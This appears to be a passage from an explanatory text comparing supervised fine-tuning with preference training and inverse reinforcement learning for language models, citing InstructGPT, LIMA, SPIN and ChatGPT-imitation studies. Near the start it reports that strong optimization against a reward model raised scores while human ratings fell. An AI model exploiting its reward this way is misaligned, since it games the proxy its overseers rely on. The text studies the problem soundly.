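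In the same experiment, Stiennon and colleagues tested whether likelihood indicates quality by checking how often people chose the summary in a pair that an SFT model rated more probable. When preference-trained models had written both summaries, the SFT model's ratings matched people's choices 50% of the time or less, no better than chance. Larger SFT models did not reliably do better. The reward model's scores matched people's choices 62% of the time. People liked the preference-trained models' summaries more than the SFT models' summaries, but the preference-trained models scored slightly lower on ROUGE, a standard measure of the overlap in wording between a summary and a human reference.

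The reward model's scores could also be misleading. As reinforcement learning optimized summaries more strongly against an early version of the reward model, people at first liked the summaries better. With further optimization, people liked them less even though the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. The 61% figure therefore comes from a model that had not been optimized too far.

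### When the demonstrations suit another purpose

Another weakness of imitation is that people may prefer a simple alternative to the texts being imitated. A common dataset pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with the "highlights" that the news sites published beside them, which researchers use as reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated the overall quality of these highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average, but gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Those sentences were about 50% longer than the highlights, but their estimated score at equal length was still higher, at 5.68.

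Suspecting a mistake, the team checked 143 of these judgments and found 20 where labelers favoured the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the highlights omitted a key point, often because their writers expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that was not in the article. The editors had written highlights that worked well enough alongside a headline, but a model that copied them perfectly would have learned to leave out what the headline says, even for users who never see one.

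A 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model trained on the highlights scored 5.40, just below its demonstrators. T5, another model fine-tuned on the same dataset, beat them with a score of 5.92. T5 generated its summaries by searching for highly probable text, and they copied heavily from the articles. Favouring its most probable output allowed T5 to improve on the demonstrators it was trained to imitate.

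The Reddit models had never trained on news summaries, so the news articles tested how well each kind of training transfers. The 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model scored 4.41. Its preference-trained counterpart scored 5.25, close to the 5.40 of the model that had trained on news, with summaries a little over half as long as that model's. In this test, at least, learning from judgments of Reddit summaries helped more on a new kind of text than learning to imitate them.

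### Requests from OpenAI's customers

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. Most of their prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked models' answers to about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which make 6 to 36 pairs, so the rankings yielded at least 198,000 comparisons, though comparisons from the same ranking overlap too much to be independent.

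Human raters preferred the final preference-trained model, InstructGPT, to the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons at the largest size, 175 billion parameters. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in the prompt in 71%. Ratings rose at each step from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with worked examples, then to SFT, then to reinforcement learning. Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way, so InstructGPT's advantage was not limited to the preferences of the people who trained it.

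The choice of demonstrations mattered about as much as the extra stage of preference training. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which consist of academic language tasks, mostly ones that a program can score. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. InstructGPT differs from these models in both data and training method, whereas the SFT model differs only in data. Against the SFT model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model won 26.8%. Labelers therefore preferred the model trained on answers to about 13,000 real or realistic requests at least 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which seems to understate the difference.

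The paper's explanation has two parts. First, public collections favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model can learn to label film reviews correctly without learning to write a story about a bear at the beach, one of the paper's sample requests. Second, the collections lacked the variety of inputs that real users send. Both problems can occur even if every answer in the collections is correct.

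The SFT models also gave unusually direct evidence that a model can get worse at predicting demonstrations while people rate its answers more highly. After one pass through the demonstrations (one epoch), further training made the models worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen. Training would usually stop at that point, but Ouyang and colleagues continued for 16 epochs because the extra training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. One plausible reason is that the models assigned more probability to particular wordings. This raises the loss sharply when a demonstration is worded differently, but it gives a reader who sees only one answer no reason to rate that answer lower.

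The 73.4% figure is harder to interpret because Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, so human preferences had already influenced the "imitation only" side of the comparison. An SFT model chosen for its loss would probably have been preferred less often. InstructGPT also started from a different SFT model than the one it beat. Its starting model had trained for two epochs with some pre-training text mixed in, although the team found that the choice of starting model made little difference to the result.

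### Invented facts and stage-by-stage scores

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, stated that the new models made up facts less often than GPT-3. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models, which were fine-tuned only on demonstrations, did so even less often. Labelers checked for invented facts in tasks where the answer should draw only on the prompt, such as summarising a document. The announcement's chart, which combines all model sizes, gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT models and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues give 21% for InstructGPT. On either figure, InstructGPT invented facts more than twice as often as the SFT models, even though people preferred it.

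The SFT models may have invented less because they wrote less. Ouyang and colleagues raise a similar possibility about another test, which measured how toxic models' continuations of web passages were. The SFT model was the least toxic, but labelers also liked its continuations least and said they followed least well from the passages. The team suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate text, which would leave less room for toxic content.

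The ranking was reversed on general knowledge. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-3 scored 22.4%, the SFT models 20.6% and InstructGPT 41.3%. Ouyang and colleagues also published automatic scores for each stage of training, which show why SFT seemed to achieve so little. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, as percentages for TruthfulQA and HellaSwag and on a scale from 0 to 100 for the others. Every test in the table included worked examples in the prompt. The last column is InstructGPT, which was trained by alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary next-token training on pre-training text.

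| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | SFT, then reinforcement learning | The same, with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
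| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers on TruthfulQA but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. Almost a quarter of the SFT model's answers were true but uninformative. When the prompt asked models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 85% of the SFT model's answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. A check for accuracy alone would have rated this model highly. Preference training raised the share of answers that were both true and informative, a measure closer to helpfulness, from 27.1% to 75.2%. It did not help every model. At 1.3 billion parameters, the preference-trained version that also used pre-training text gave slightly fewer true answers than the SFT model and only slightly more that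 were both true and informative.

SFT scored within about five points of GPT-3 on the five older tests. Reinforcement learning on the reward model then lowered scores by 14 points on SQuADv2, 13 on QuAC and about 8 on both DROP and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by mixing in next-token training on pre-training text, the broadest form of imitation. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model did not recover most of it, even at 100 times the usual strength in tests on the smallest model.

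Mixing in the pre-training text restored 18 points on SQuADv2 but made little difference to how often labelers preferred the model's answers. Their preferences, gathered on customers' requests, barely reflected a loss of skill that was obvious on tests with checkable answers. Judging the model only by its win rate would have missed this loss, and relying only on such tests would have missed most of what customers wanted.

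### The case for demonstrations alone

Some later work suggests that well-chosen demonstrations can largely align a model with human preferences. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully selected examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), summarises the result as alignment performance comparable to that of much larger models. Zhou and colleagues explained it by the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and skill during pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it the manner in which to answer users, for which a thousand examples may well be enough.

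OpenAI's own results lend the hypothesis some support. SFT took 0.13% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3, and all of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 1.6%, which leaves little scope for teaching new skills. OpenAI described the procedure as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The DROP scores fit this description too. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT. With worked examples, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, so it had kept the skill and lost only the habit of answering in the form the test expected. The poor results of the million-example FLAN and T0 models are also consistent with LIMA's claim that the choice of demonstrations matters more than their number.

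None of this makes preference training redundant. The hypothesis concerns where a model's abilities come from, and leaves open which kind of training best draws them out. OpenAI held much the same view of pre-training and still used human comparisons. Matching larger models is also different from matching a preference-trained version of the same model. Ouyang and colleagues made the second comparison, using 13 times as many demonstrations as LIMA, and the SFT model lost nearly three-quarters of the time. However, those demonstrations may have been less carefully selected than LIMA's.

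Careful selection is a way of using human judgment. Someone who picks 1,000 answers for their quality and consistent style has rejected others, and the model learns from those choices. LIMA is therefore good evidence that human judgment can reach a model through the choice of demonstrations, without a reward model. It is much weaker evidence about demonstrations that someone has checked only for correctness. In the ibuprofen example, LIMA's method is closer to keeping the C answers than to removing the D answers.

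Archit Sharma and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024, to preference training with AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the people who compare answers. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites their finding that SFT alone, on demonstrations from a stronger model, can produce a better model than this kind of preference training.

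The objection has force because developers often use a weak model to write the demonstrations and a strong one to judge the answers. Preference training is then the first stage to use the strong model's knowledge, so it will look impressive whether or not comparisons are a good way to convey that knowledge. If the strong model also writes the demonstrations, SFT benefits from the same knowledge, and the advantage of preference training may vanish. A fair test has to use equally strong models to write the demonstrations and judge the answers.

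The finding is weaker evidence against preference training in general. It agrees with the theory, since imitation can achieve more when the demonstrator is better. It also depends on having a better model to copy, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have, and it concerns judgments made by a machine. In the InstructGPT experiment, the same team of people wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, so the advantage of preference training there can't have come from a more capable teacher. It could still have come from people's tendency to judge answers better than they write them.

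Sharma and colleagues' point does apply to the Reddit experiment. The demonstrators were members of the public who quickly wrote a line or two about their own posts, while the judges were paid workers whom the researchers had trained, monitored and in some cases dismissed for poor performance. The same pool of workers then decided which models were best, so the SFT models were judged by different standards from those of the demonstrators they had learned from.

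### More data, a different signal or the model's own answers

Even with equally good teachers, the preference-trained models in both experiments had three advantages at once. They were trained on more human work, because they used comparisons as well as demonstrations. The extra work was also of a different kind, since people judged between answers instead of writing them. Finally, the preference-trained models were trained on answers they had generated themselves, whereas the SFT models were trained only on answers written by people.

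Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair comparison would have required spending a similar amount of labelers' time on high-quality demonstrations and fine-tuning a model on those. Their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours, and they judged the extra expense prohibitive. Ouyang and colleagues had better demonstrations, but they still trained InstructGPT using 33,000 ranked prompts that the SFT model never used. Some of the 73.4% might therefore have gone to an SFT model trained on several times as many demonstrations, though how much is hard to guess. On the Reddit task, more demonstrations of the same quality could at best have raised the 43% to about 50%, unless the model learned only its demonstrators' better habits. Better demonstrations could have raised it further.

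A side experiment by Stiennon and colleagues partly separates the effect of the preference judgments from that of further training. They left the SFT model as it was, sampled many summaries of the same post from it, and used the reward model to pick the best. At a given average reward, people found these summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning. The SFT model could evidently write better summaries than it usually did, but lacked a way to identify them. For this task, reinforcement learning seems to have added little beyond building the selection into the model, which avoids having to generate dozens of summaries to keep one.

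That result may not extend to longer work, such as a long conversation or a program of several hundred lines. Errors have more room to compound there, so training a model on its own output might matter much more than it does for a summary of 48 tokens. Picking the best of many summaries also doesn't settle the question of human effort, because the reward model used to pick them was trained on all the extra comparisons.

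Jiang and colleagues reviewed applied studies from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing tendency to combine SFT with reinforcement learning. The rewards have also become more varied. For reasoning tasks, many of the systems in the review reward correct final answers instead of using human preferences. A recent model's gains after SFT therefore can't be credited to preference training without checking what the later stage rewarded, because a higher accuracy score may simply be the result of rewarding accuracy.

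## Experiments that keep the demonstrations and change the training method

OpenAI's experiments don't show whether imitation fell short because the demonstrations lacked information about what people like or because SFT failed to extract it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the same demonstrations and replacing SFT with another training method. If the new method produces a better model, at least part of the limit comes from maximum-likelihood training.

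### Inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

The main alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain what the demonstrator did. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, adapted it to language models, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, gave a simpler version of the procedure:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on the demonstrations with SFT.
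2. The model writes its own answer to each demonstrated prompt.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these pairs as they would in RLHF, but they always count the demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Nobody compares the two.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

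Suppose the demonstrator usually asks which tablets the user takes, and the SFT model rarely does. The reward model can use this question to distinguish their answers, so it gives higher scores to answers that include it. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model ask more often. Once the model asks as often as the demonstrator, the question no longer distinguishes them, and the reward for asking stops growing.

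This stopping point limits what the method can achieve. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The method looks for the reward whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. If the reward can take any value, $\pi_r$ can be any distribution over the answers that the SFT model is able to write. The search then ends at the same faithful copy of the demonstrator that SFT aims for. Any advantage over SFT has to come from limits on the reward model, from the finite amount of data or from the way training proceeds in practice.

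Li and colleagues illustrate such a limit with three possible answers and a single demonstration. To apply this to the ibuprofen example, suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often and the demonstration is C. SFT, trained to convergence, gives C a probability of 1. If the reward can only range from 0 to 3$\beta$, inverse reinforcement learning can give C a probability of at most $e^3/(2+e^3)$, or 0.91, which leaves 0.045 each for A and B. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that A and B keep some probability, because a pre-trained model's other answers may also be useful, but it would be a drawback if C were the only good answer.

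They also derived a version without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each demonstration and lowers the probability of the model's own answer to the same prompt. This closely resembles self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The contrast with the model's own answers seems to add information, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that a simplified, linear form of SPIN makes exactly the same average update as SFT. The reason is that a model's probabilities always sum to 1, so

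$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

Lowering the probability of a model's fresh samples, in proportion to how often the model generates them, therefore has no net effect. The same argument applies to the update Li and colleagues derived. The versions people run in practice differ from SFT because they use a non-linear loss and reuse samples from an earlier stage of training.

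### Gains over supervised fine-tuning

Li and colleagues trained models on only the chosen answers from a dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, discarding the rejected ones. On held-out pairs, the SFT model assigned higher probability to the rejected answers, while models trained with either version of inverse reinforcement learning assigned higher probability to the chosen ones. This is evidence that the demonstrations contained information about people's preferences that SFT had not extracted.

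The tests of the finished models are less convincing. Inverse reinforcement learning with a separate reward model produced answers that scored higher than those of SFT, but the model used to score them was also used to select the 10,000 demonstrations. The version without a separate reward model raised the average score of Zephyr-7B, which had already been through SFT, from 59.48 to 61.03 on six standard tests. Two rounds of SPIN reached 61.02. On the much smaller Pythia-1.4B, the average rose from 37.27 to 37.69 at best. These tests have answer keys, so they measure accuracy and are weak evidence about preference.

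Zeng and colleagues tested their procedure on summaries of Reddit posts, using 10,000 demonstrations written by a preference-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. With GPT-4o as the judge, an SFT model with 1 billion parameters won 24% of comparisons against this demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 33%, still well below the 50% that a perfect copy would score.

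A second experiment further trained an SFT version of Mistral-7B on conversations from UltraChat, a public collection. The model's score on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates conversations out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. With SPIN, the score reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second. One possible cause is that SPIN assumes a demonstration is always better than the model's own answer. As the model improves, more of its answers equal or surpass the demonstrations, but SPIN still trains the model to avoid them.

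Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, avoid this assumption. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They first run SFT and then use the change it made as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{pre-trained}}(y \mid x)}.$$

An answer earns a high reward if SFT made it much more probable. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model further in the same direction, past the point where it would match the demonstrator. Suppose the pre-trained model wrote A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and SFT changed each to a third, so that C gained the most. With a penalty weight of 1, fully optimised reinforcement learning raises C's probability to 0.69, and the average of the invented preference scores from the ibuprofen example rises from 0.53 to 0.73. If the pre-trained model had instead written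 A 10% of the time and C 50%, the same procedure would have favoured A, and the average would have fallen to 0.40. The method can therefore exceed the demonstrator's preference score, but only when SFT moved the model towards answers that people like.

Zhang and colleagues' method usually helped in their experiments. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 326,000 demonstrations, then applied the method using prompts from another dataset, without its answers. The model's average across four benchmarks rose from 29.96 to 32.43. Continuing SFT for six passes through the data instead of two lowered it to 24.22, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. They also report that PPO with a reward model trained on real preferences barely improved on SFT for another model, Llama3-8B. But they give no score for that comparison on AlpacaEval, the only one of the four benchmarks that measures something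 like preference.

Longer answers may account for part of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 to the SFT stage, their method raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 16.2% to 21.2%, but the length-corrected score fell from 22.6% to 21.7%. Llama3-8B showed the same pattern.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) rewards a model for writing answers close in meaning to the demonstration. The model writes eight answers to each prompt. An embedding model then turns each answer and the demonstration into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. Each answer's reward is the cosine of the angle between its list and the demonstration's, so an answer similar in meaning to the demonstration scores close to 1.

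Unlike the SFT loss, this reward can tolerate harmless changes of wording. An embedding model should give "checked" and "reviewed" almost the same score. But it may also fail to distinguish "raise" from "lower", since they appear in similar contexts. RLSR also uses knowledge from outside the demonstrations, because the embedding model learned from other texts which differences in wording matter.

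Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100,000 demonstrations from each of two collections. With the smaller of their two embedding models, RLSR beat SFT on between 9 and 16 of 18 standard benchmarks, partly because it avoided damaging the models' existing abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-7B scored 81.5% before fine-tuning, 73.5% after SFT on one of the collections and 83.2% after RLSR. The comparison favours RLSR somewhat, because SFT used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) ten times as high as RLSR's for this model and may have overwritten more of the model's existing abilities.

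| Experiment | Model and demonstrations | Measure | SFT | New method | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, 50,000 conversations | Average of six tests | 59.48 | 61.03 | Answer keys |
| Zeng and colleagues | Pythia-1B, 10,000 summaries | Win rate against the demonstrator | 24% | 33% | Judge model |
| Zeng and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraChat conversations | MT-Bench | 5.37 | 6.60 | Judge model |
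| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, 326,000 demonstrations | Average of four benchmarks | 29.96 | 32.43 | Automatic checks and a judge model |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-7B, 100,000 demonstrations | AlpacaEval win rate | 21.01% | 26.34% | Judge model |

None of these experiments used human raters, and judge models have their own biases, so the gains in the table are weaker evidence about preference satisfaction than OpenAI's human comparisons. The gains still suggest that SFT doesn't extract everything useful from the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues got their best AlpacaEval result for Qwen-7B, 30.73%, by running SFT and then RLSR, so RLSR worked better as an addition to SFT than as a replacement.

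### Why a detour through a reward model can help

It is puzzling that these methods work, because by the data-processing inequality, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it was fitted to. A model's own answers add no information about those preferences either, because the same reward model scores them.

Swamy and colleagues studied the puzzle using human choices between pairs of answers instead of demonstrations. They compared two ways of using those pairs. Offline training fits the language model directly to the pairs, as DPO does. Online training, like RLHF, uses a reward model to score the language model's own answers.

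Under ideal conditions, the two should give the same result. If the penalty only discourages the model from concentrating on a few answers, the best policy for a reward $r$ gives an answer a probability of $e^{r(x,y)}/Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \pi_r(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_r(y_2 \mid x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Every reward model therefore has a matching language model that predicts people's choices equally well, and the best-fitting reward model leads to the best-fitting language model. This holds if the two kinds of model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

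In practice, online training worked better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues compared the two using Pythia models and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. Both kinds of training started from the same SFT model and used DPO with the same settings and number of training steps. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair for DPO. When GPT-4o judged the results, the win rate for online training was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

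Several familiar explanations for the gap did poorly in further tests. One is that online training keeps the model closer to its starting point, which protects it where the human data are sparse. Swamy and colleagues accept that this probably contributes, but the gap appeared even though both methods used the same penalty for moving away from that point. Another is that a model's own samples make the optimisation easier without changing its solution. More samples should then help more, but when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, the win rate hardly changed.

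Reward models might also benefit more from varied data than language models do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which every summary came from a single SFT model and GPT-4o chose the preferred summaries. Online training still improved on offline DPO.

The remaining explanation was that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared reward models that give a whole answer one score with others that add up a language model's token probabilities. The whole-answer models were better at predicting held-out choices and at picking the best of many new summaries. But they were already better on familiar kinds of answer, and the experiment didn't explain why. All the models started from the same network and learned from the same pairs, so differences in starting network or training data could not explain why one kind was easier to learn.

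Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the generation-verification gap, since judging an output can be simpler than producing one for a model too. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing one from any starting point requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. They argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so training finds a simple judge quickly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best according to some simple judge.

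A learner that considers fewer patterns of behaviour may need far fewer examples. Imagine 1,000 questions about medicines, where an assistant can either ask which tablets the user takes or answer immediately. There are $2^{1000}$ possible patterns of behaviour, and a learner that considers them all may need an example of every question. If it considers only ten simple rules, such as "ask whenever the medicines could interact", a few well-chosen examples could be enough to identify the right one. This approach fails if none of the ten rules is right, and Joshi and colleagues construct cases showing that maximizing likelihood can select a bad policy even from a small set of rules.

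### When the advantage should vanish

This explanation predicts that online training will lose its advantage when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first test shortened the summaries to two words. Choosing two words takes almost no planning, so a model that can score every two-word summary can easily write the best one. Online training's win rate was at most about one percentage point higher than offline DPO's.

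The other test used ROUGE-L in place of people's preferences. ROUGE-L measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A judge would have to know the reference for every post to apply this measure accurately, and a model that knew the reference could output it directly. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the models still had room to improve.

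Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. A post has few sensible two-word summaries, so the training pairs may cover most of them. Offline training would then do well even if its usual weakness were sparse data. If a reward model cannot learn to predict ROUGE-L, it will give poor guidance whatever the reason for its success elsewhere.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage will disappear with unlimited data, because the language model could learn exactly what to do everywhere from enough comparisons. Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data and found that the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for it to disappear. If so, the experiment couldn't have counted against the explanation. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Their main evidence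 comes from a single task, with small models and GPT-4o as the judge.

They expect the same reasoning to apply to demonstrations, and it could plausibly explain the gains from inverse reinforcement learning. A reward model trained to distinguish a pharmacist's answers from a language model's may learn a simple rule, such as to prefer answers that ask about other medicines. It can then apply that rule to prompts the pharmacist never answered. A model trained with SFT has to learn both when to ask and how to word every part of the reply.

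### Can imitation teach what people can only judge?

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) is the source of the practitioners' maxim that imitation can teach anything a person can demonstrate, but nothing a person can only judge. The book also assigns "form" to SFT and "taste" to preference training. But the experiments it draws on use rewards that a program can check, such as passing a unit test, so they don't directly test what imitation can teach about human taste.

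OpenAI's Reddit experiment supports the maxim, since only the models trained on labelers' judgments surpassed the posters' own summaries. Inverse reinforcement learning on those summaries would probably not have closed the gap, because its reward stops changing once the model's summaries are indistinguishable from the posters'.

The summary experiment by Zeng and colleagues is a counterexample to the maxim that imitation can't teach qualities people can judge but not demonstrate. The demonstrations came from a model that had learned from human judgments, so they had qualities that people had chosen but couldn't necessarily have produced themselves. The smaller model learned from these demonstrations without any human comparisons. As training proceeded, its reward model became better at predicting held-out human choices between summaries, even though it had never trained on such choices. Imitation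 can therefore pass on qualities that people could only judge, once another system has turned their judgments into demonstrations. Someone still has to make those judgments, and the maxim holds for developers whose only demonstrators are people working unaided.

### What no training method can recover

Demonstrations may not show which accurate answers users prefer or what the demonstrator would prefer to write, and changing the training method cannot recover this missing information. For example, two pharmacists might send the same curt warning to every user. One thinks a curt warning is best, while the other would rather ask about the user's tablets but has only ten seconds for each reply. Their demonstrations are identical, so any method that uses only the demonstrations will produce the same model from both, and that model cannot satisfy both pharmacists.

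Zeng and colleagues learned a reward model from UltraChat, and over two rounds its average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers, rose from 55.9% to 69.8%. Its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, slightly worse than guessing. A likely explanation is that the demonstrations were mostly ordinary, helpful conversations and contained few refusals of dangerous requests. The reward model learned to distinguish those conversations from the language model's own, so its training did little to make it score refusals highly.

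Even when a demonstrator's behaviour does express a preference, many different rewards can explain it, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 in an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a reward of zero for every action is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour optimal. A learner therefore needs another principle for choosing among the possible rewards. Ng and Russell suggested favouring simple rewards, and rewards under which the demonstrator's actions are clearly better than the alternatives.

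The methods for language models avoid the problem by assuming a particular link between reward and behaviour. The formula for $\pi_r$ describes a demonstrator who starts from default habits and gives an answer more often the more she values it. Once the default habits and $\beta$ are fixed, her behaviour determines the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the ranking of answers. But the demonstrations don't reveal her default habits.

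Suppose a pharmacist writes A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. If her default is to write all three equally often, the formula implies that she values C most. Now suppose her employer supplies a template that makes C the default 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. If her behaviour stays the same, she writes A three times as often as the default, and C less often. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards are 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −0.29 for C, so the formula now implies that she values A most.

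Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann extended the argument in 2018 to people who make mistakes. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the process by which a person turns wants into actions. A pharmacist who always writes A could be a perfect planner who values A, a perfectly bad planner who hates A and always does the opposite of what she wants, or someone whose actions have nothing to do with her wants. All three descriptions predict the same demonstrations, so more examples of the same behaviour would not show which one is true.

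Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler descriptions doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because some absurd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about how people go wrong, and that it can't get these assumptions by observing behaviour.

Human comparisons reduce the first of these problems because they can cover answers that no demonstrator would write. The second remains, since choosing between two answers is also behaviour. When a worried user picks answer D, the false reassurance about ibuprofen, they may want comfort more than safety, but the choice is equally consistent with wanting safety and not knowing that the answer is wrong.

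## Experiments on copying a source that knows more than the model

Developers often take demonstrations from a stronger model instead of from people. They record its answers to prompts and fine-tune a weaker model on them. Researchers call this distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the weaker one as the student. The teacher's answers depend on facts and skills that the student may lack, so the student can learn to write like the teacher without becoming as accurate.

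### Copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several teams fine-tuned small public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own copies. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. More than half of the examples were conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT.

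About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because ties count in the copy's favour, a copy identical to ChatGPT would score above 50%, but the result was far better than the team had expected. Training on more of ChatGPT's output hardly changed the ratings, while starting from a larger model improved them.

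Tests with answer keys gave a different picture. Natural Questions consists of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, and ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix made both models worse at factual questions and did not improve their programming or their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

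The drop on Natural Questions probably overstates how much knowledge the copies lost. An answer scores only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that has learned to reply in full paragraphs can lose points for a correct answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspected such a mismatch between the conversational training data and the short-answer tests. The 6,000 short questions may have helped for the same reason, since they were too few to cover many of the facts tested but could teach the model the expected answer format. Format is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress on MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option.

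### Separating style from content

To find out why the crowd workers were so impressed, Gudibande and colleagues measured features of an answer that require no knowledge of its subject. They compared each copy's answers with ChatGPT's, then compared two sets of ChatGPT's own answers to see how closely a perfect copy would match.

Fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers made it match ChatGPT's tone almost completely but did not improve its accuracy. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so in 81% of them, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of LLaMA's answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% after only 20 million tokens.

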